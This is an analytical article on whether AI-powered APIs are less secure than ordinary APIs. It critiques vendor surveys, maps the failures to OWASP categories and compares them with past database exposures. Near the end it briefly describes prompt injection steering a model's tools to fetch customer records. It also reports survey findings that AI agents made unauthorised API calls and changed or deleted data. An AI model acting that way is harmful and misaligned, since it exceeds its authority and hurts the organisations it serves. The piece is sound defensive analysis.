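A fair comparison of AI APIs with APIs in general needs both figures to come from the same survey. BetaNews' *94 percent of companies have had security incidents with production APIs* describes a 2022 survey by Salt Security, which sells API protection, in which 94% of companies said they had experienced security problems with working APIs in the past year. Akamai's own survey put the share with an API security incident at 76% for 2022. Both surveys covered APIs in general, so AI can't explain the 18-point gap. Salt and Akamai questioned different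 people and probably worded the question differently. Such differences could easily produce an equally large gap between one vendor's figure for AI APIs and another's for ordinary ones.

A comparison must also use the same definitions for AI-powered APIs and other APIs. Wallarm counted static keys as weak in its 89% figure for AI-powered APIs. Many payment, mapping and email services also give their customers static keys, so the same rule might produce a similar percentage for APIs without AI.

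Comparing AI APIs with APIs in general requires figures from the same period, because attacks on all APIs are increasing. Akamai's customers each faced an average of 258 API attacks a day in 2025, up from 121 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Average Number of Daily API Attacks Up 113% Annually* (2026). A 2025 figure for AI APIs would therefore look high beside a 2024 figure for all APIs, even if attackers targeted both kinds equally often.

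Age is harder to account for. Exposure of AI tools grew by more than 60% in nine months, according to eSecurity Planet, so more than a third of the exposed tools were new. Suppose that 40% of APIs less than a year old have a weak login, compared with 10% of older ones, and that AI makes no difference. If 80% of AI APIs are less than a year old but only 20% of other APIs are, then 34% of AI APIs will have a weak login (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 16% of the others. AI would appear to double the risk, even though the difference would be due entirely to age.

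An insurer can use the 34% and 16% without adjusting for the APIs' age to judge which customers are likely to have trouble this year. But finding out whether AI itself makes APIs less secure requires comparing new AI APIs with other new APIs.

A fair comparison should also use services that do similar jobs. Trend Micro's *API Security Exposed* (2024) searched one cloud provider's addresses for APISIX and Kong, two gateways that companies put in front of ordinary APIs. LiteLLM is the natural AI counterpart. Scanning for all three on the same day and testing each one's administrative endpoints would be much fairer than comparing Ollama with a bank's payment API.

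AI APIs and ordinary APIs overlap. Nordic APIs' *AI Amplifies Existing API Security Weaknesses* cites a finding by the API company Zuplo that 58% of MCP servers wrap an existing API. If the existing API lets one customer read another's orders, the MCP server in front of it may do the same. A survey could count that one mistake as a failure of AI, of ordinary APIs or of both.

AI products also vary widely in how often they answer without a credential. In Hou and colleagues' tests, about 80% of Ollama services did, but fewer than 1% of Open WebUI services did. A comparison with other software could therefore make AI look much worse or much better, depending on which AI product the researcher tests.

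### Akamai's "more unsecure than their counterparts"

Akamai's 2025 report calls AI-powered APIs "more unsecure than their counterparts". The claim appears to rest on Wallarm's figures of 57% and 89%. Neither the passages where Wallarm published those figures nor Help Net Security's article about them gives equivalents for other APIs, so Akamai apparently had nothing to compare them with.

Akamai's only evidence of its own at that point is a 2024 survey in which security teams in retail and e-commerce named APIs in generative AI tools as the main cause of their API incidents. The survey covers one industry, relies on the teams' own judgement, and doesn't account for how many such APIs the retailers had. If they had recently connected AI tools to hundreds of systems, those APIs could cause the most incidents even though each one was no riskier than other APIs.

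Akamai's blog post *The AI-Powered Reboot* makes the claim more strongly. It describes AI-powered APIs as "even less secure than the human-powered ones", presumably meaning APIs without AI, and adds that they "weren't properly tested", which Wallarm's percentages don't measure.

Akamai has since collected better data for its *API Security Impact Study* (April 2026), which surveyed 1,840 security professionals in ten countries. Of these, 1,598 (87%) reported at least one API security incident in the past 12 months. The kinds of incident this group reported most often were attacks on APIs linked to AI (42%), followed by missing or insufficient access controls (37%).

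With 1,598 respondents, chance is unlikely to explain AI's lead, but the question's categories may explain much of it. The nine percentages add up to 282%, so the average respondent chose almost three types of incident. "Linked to AI" describes what the attacker targeted, while "missing access controls" describes how the attacker got in, so an incident in which a stranger uses an AI API without a login belongs under both. An incident at a payment API could be classified only by method, because the question had no category for that target.

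The survey also can't be used to calculate an incident rate per AI-linked API. Akamai reports a median of more than 5,900 APIs per enterprise but doesn't estimate how many are connected to AI. It acknowledges that companies themselves find this hard to work out, so some respondents probably guessed when they classified an incident.

When Akamai asked the same people what caused their incidents, AI dropped to joint fifth. Misconfiguration led with 54%, and 40% blamed a lack of authentication controls. Vulnerabilities in AI-linked APIs tied with poor inventory or oversight at 35%. Respondents evidently attributed many attacks on AI-linked APIs to ordinary faults.

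Akamai also writes that organisations are least prepared for attacks on AI-linked APIs, but the gap is small. In its data, 49% called themselves well or fully prepared for such attacks, compared with 51% to 56% for the other eight types.

### Intruder's "any other software"

Intruder's claim is broader than Akamai's. Marr describes the AI infrastructure in Intruder's study as "more vulnerable, exposed, open, and misconfigured on average" than any other software the company had investigated. The Hacker News published a version without "on average", which makes the claim seem to apply to all AI software rather than typical AI software.

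Neither article names the other software or gives any figures for it. The figures for AI also vary more by product than the claim suggests. Across the four products for which Marr gives numbers, 1,793 of about 20,150 servers (9%) lacked a login or answered a stranger's prompt. Without Ollama, the total is 141 of about 14,950 (just under 1%), and many kinds of ordinary software could have a similar rate.

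Marr also cites a test of one AI tool, which the article doesn't name. More than 90% of the copies in the sample had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later, none of the copies had a fix for a new flaw, disclosed overnight, that allowed remote code execution. Software of any kind would do badly in a check made so soon after disclosure.

Intruder's judgement still deserves some weight, because its staff examine exposed software for a living and specialists can notice that a field is unusually careless before anyone has measured it. Within a couple of days of laboratory work, Intruder's staff found a way to run their own code in a popular AI project. Intruder could test its impression by publishing the same four measurements (exposure, known flaws, missing logins and unsafe settings) for a few ordinary products it has already studied.

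### Most of these failures were on a list in 2019

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes the best-known list of API security risks. OWASP (2019) named ten categories in the first edition, three years before ChatGPT, and revised them in 2023. Most of the failures that researchers now report in AI services fit the 2019 categories, as far as one can tell from the published descriptions.

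| Failure in an AI service | Category in 2019 | Category in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An Ollama server answers anyone | Broken User Authentication | Broken Authentication |
| An MCP server runs a tool for a caller who has no permission | Broken Function Level Authorization | Broken Function Level Authorization |
| A stranger uses up the owner's computing power | Lack of Resources & Rate Limiting | Unrestricted Resource Consumption |
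| A company forgets a test server that holds customer records | Improper Assets Management | Improper Inventory Management |
| LiteLLM puts a caller's key into a database query | Injection | No category of its own |
| An attacker makes a server contact a machine of the attacker's choice | No category of its own | Server Side Request Forgery |

The list doesn't provide a baseline rate, because OWASP ranks the risks without measuring how many APIs have each one. According to Woods (2021), the first edition's three authors and about 35 contributors began with public data on vulnerabilities and bug bounties, and also drew on the experience of penetration testers, people whom companies pay to attack their systems.

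Shkedy's *Call for Data* (2022) asked vendors and other organisations for measurements to inform the second edition of the OWASP API Security Top 10, the first such request for this list. Too few responded for a useful statistical analysis, according to Invicti's *What’s missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* (2023), so the team studied incident reports and consulted experts instead. Invicti's main criticism is that the new edition folds injection into a vaguer category, "Unsafe Consumption of APIs", and the LiteLLM flaw of 2026 suggests this criticism was fair.

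More recent surveys also find familiar problems in ordinary APIs. *API Security Lags as AI Adoption Accelerates, Report Finds* (Apostol, 2025) describes a Salt survey of 386 security leaders in which the most common problems were vulnerabilities (41%), exposure of sensitive data (34%) and authentication (33%). Salt Security (2026) surveyed another 327 professionals in early 2026. Salt's surveys show what security staff encounter, but they don't measure how many APIs have each problem.

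According to Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 77.1% of attack attempts on its customers' systems used at least one method from OWASP's list, and 95.8% came from senders who had already authenticated. Salt says these senders are increasingly rogue AI agents with valid credentials. The 95.8% figure doesn't show this, because it would also include attempts by people using stolen passwords or ordinary accounts.

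That percentage seems to contradict the honeypot studies, in which strangers mostly arrived without credentials. The difference is probably due to the kinds of systems each group watched. Salt's customers run business APIs that usually require a login, so an attacker needs an account to get far, whereas an imitation Ollama server lets everyone in. Neither result shows that attackers behave differently because a service uses AI.

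Salt also found attacks on API endpoints connected to AI agents in 26.3% of the customer environments where it studied them. It could have fairly compared this with the rate for the same customers' endpoints that aren't connected to agents, but it didn't publish that rate.

### A comparison made with one method

Wallarm found that 59% of API vulnerabilities published in 2025 could be exploited without authentication, but most of these were unrelated to AI. Even if all 786 AI-related vulnerabilities required no authentication, the rate among the other 10,267 would still be about 56%.

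The breach data in the same report also support this. Wallarm attributed 31 of 60 breaches to broken authentication and placed nine of the 60 at AI companies, so at least 22 of the 31 happened outside AI companies.

Wallarm also sorted the 245 flaws that CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2025, using the same rules for all of them. Of all the comparisons in the surveys, this comes closest to like-for-like. The last row of the table below is calculated from Wallarm's other figures.

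| Exploited flaws added in 2025 | Number | Attack possible over a network | No account needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-related | 106 | 77% | 58% |
| AI-related | 58 | 62% | 52% |
| All | 245 | 51% | 44% |
| Not AI-related | 187 | About 48% | About 42% |

Of the exploited AI flaws, 52% required no account, compared with about 42% of other exploited flaws. With only 58 AI flaws, the margin of error on the 52% is about 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance. AI flaws also did slightly better than API flaws on both measures. Wallarm didn't publish separate results for the 21 flaws it classed as both AI and API flaws, which are needed to compare AI APIs directly with other APIs.

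The AI label is also questionable. By Wallarm's count, AI accounted for 24% of the exploited flaws but only 3% of all vulnerabilities published that year. If the two figures were comparable, attackers would have been about nine times as likely to exploit an AI flaw as any other, a remarkable finding that Wallarm doesn't mention. Its rules for the KEV catalog, which use keywords and the type of product, probably counted many more things as AI than its rules for all vulnerabilities did.

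In its 2025 edition, Wallarm wrote that AI "didn't just amplify traditional risks" but created new ones. A year later, it concluded that AI makes familiar API failures more frequent and more serious but doesn't add an entirely new class of vulnerability. The later view fits the evidence better, at least for software flaws.

### Databases that anyone could open

New software often has open default settings, and databases had this problem a decade before AI servers did. Many early installations of MongoDB, a database program, accepted connections from any address and required no password. In February 2015, students at Saarland University in Germany reported almost 40,000 MongoDB databases open on the internet. In January 2017, attackers erased tens of thousands of them and left ransom notes, then did the same to thousands of servers running Elasticsearch, a search and database program. Some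 open Redis servers let a visitor write a login key to the disk and take over the machine.

For comparison, Censys found about 10,600 Ollama servers on one day in September 2025 after removing likely decoys, and about 1,570 of them answered a test prompt. The counting methods differ too much to prove that MongoDB was worse. But given the MongoDB figure, the claim that AI infrastructure is the most exposed software anyone has seen is hard to accept without evidence, especially since an open database usually returns its contents at the first request.

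The database companies eventually changed their defaults. Redis began refusing outside connections to servers without a password in 2016. In late 2017, MongoDB made every installation accept only local connections by default. Elasticsearch's makers charged for basic login features until 2019 and switched them on by default in 2022. But old installations stayed online for years. In July 2020, an automated attack wiped thousands of open databases, mostly Elasticsearch and MongoDB.

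These cases weaken the claim that AI is uniquely insecure, but they also make today's AI developers look worse. MongoDB's developers could say that few people had foreseen the problem, but anyone who released a server without a login in 2024 could have learned from the ransom attacks of 2017. Ollama's developers adopted the localhost default that MongoDB eventually chose, but not Redis's stricter rule.

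### What a stranger gains from an AI service

Even if AI APIs fail no more often than others, a failure may do more harm. Almost any criminal can use an open AI server straight away to generate text. SentinelLABS gives spam, phishing messages and disinformation as examples, all produced at the owner's expense. A stolen customer database, by contrast, is worth little until the thief finds a buyer or a way to use it.

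Running up someone else's bill through an API isn't new, though. Akamai describes an attack in early 2025 on an online shop whose API sent text messages to customers' phones. The attackers used more than 200 network addresses but a single authentication token to send 11,057 requests. Of these, 5,659 succeeded, and the shop had to pay its messaging provider. The attackers apparently wanted only to cost the shop money. Someone who steals access to a model can also keep or resell the output, which gives them a stronger reason to attack and to continue for as long as possible.

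AI services also tend to store keys to accounts on other services. Marr found chatbots whose software displayed their model provider's API keys in plain text. Ordinary gateways and automation programs store credentials too, so this is a difference of degree. However, a thief who steals a model provider's key can start running up charges within seconds.

Tools are the most important difference between AI APIs and other APIs, but the best-known figure on them is easy to misread. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the Ollama hosts in its study advertised "tool calling". It says in its summary that this enables the hosts to execute code, access APIs and interact with outside systems, and it rates tool-enabled servers without authentication as the most severe risk it found.

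In tool calling, a program sends the model a question and a description of the available tools, such as a function that looks up an order. The model can reply with a structured request to call that function with a particular order number. The program decides whether to run the function and, if it does, sends the result back to the model, which uses it to write an answer. With Ollama, the program that runs the tool is normally separate from the server, and the word "tools" in the server's description means that an installed model can write such requests.

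The 48% therefore doesn't show that a stranger could operate anything through those servers. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama has to supply the tools and gains no access to the owner's. The percentage partly reflects which models are popular, since many recent models support tool calling whether or not the owner uses it. SentinelLABS relied on what the hosts reported about themselves and didn't test whether any tools were connected.

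SentinelLABS also suggests that a stranger could ask an exposed system about private documents, for example to summarise a project roadmap or list the API keys in a company's code. This could work if the exposed service is the application that searches the documents, but it wouldn't normally work on the Ollama server behind that application, which receives only the passages the application sends with each question.

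The danger is real where the exposed service runs the tools itself. Marr describes an open Flowise server with tools for writing files and running code. An attacker could probably have used it to take over the machine. Intruder found about 90 open Flowise servers, in sectors including government and finance. That is far fewer than 48% of 175,000 hosts (about 84,000), but it is better evidence of what an intruder could do.

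Tools also create a weakness that requiring a login doesn't fix. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, a document or an image. If the model follows them, it may use its tools on the attacker's behalf, with the permissions of a user who logged in properly. In Akamai's example, an attacker tricks an AI application into requesting customer records, and the API behind it supplies them because the request looks legitimate. OWASP's API list has no category for prompt injection, but OWASP covers it in a separate list for language-model applications. The first version of that list, published in 2023, ranked it first.

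An AI agent can also misuse its tools without an attacker. In Salt's survey from the second half of 2026, 49.8% of respondents knew or suspected that an agent had done something in the past year that their organisation hadn't intended or authorised. Of these, 53.9% (about 27% of all respondents) said it involved an outside API call or transaction, and 41.9% (about 21% of all respondents) said the agent had changed or deleted data. Some of the suspicions may be wrong, and an unintended action can be trivial. But only 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop a misbehaving agent, so in most of these organisations an intruder who gained control of an agent could keep using its tools until a person stepped in.
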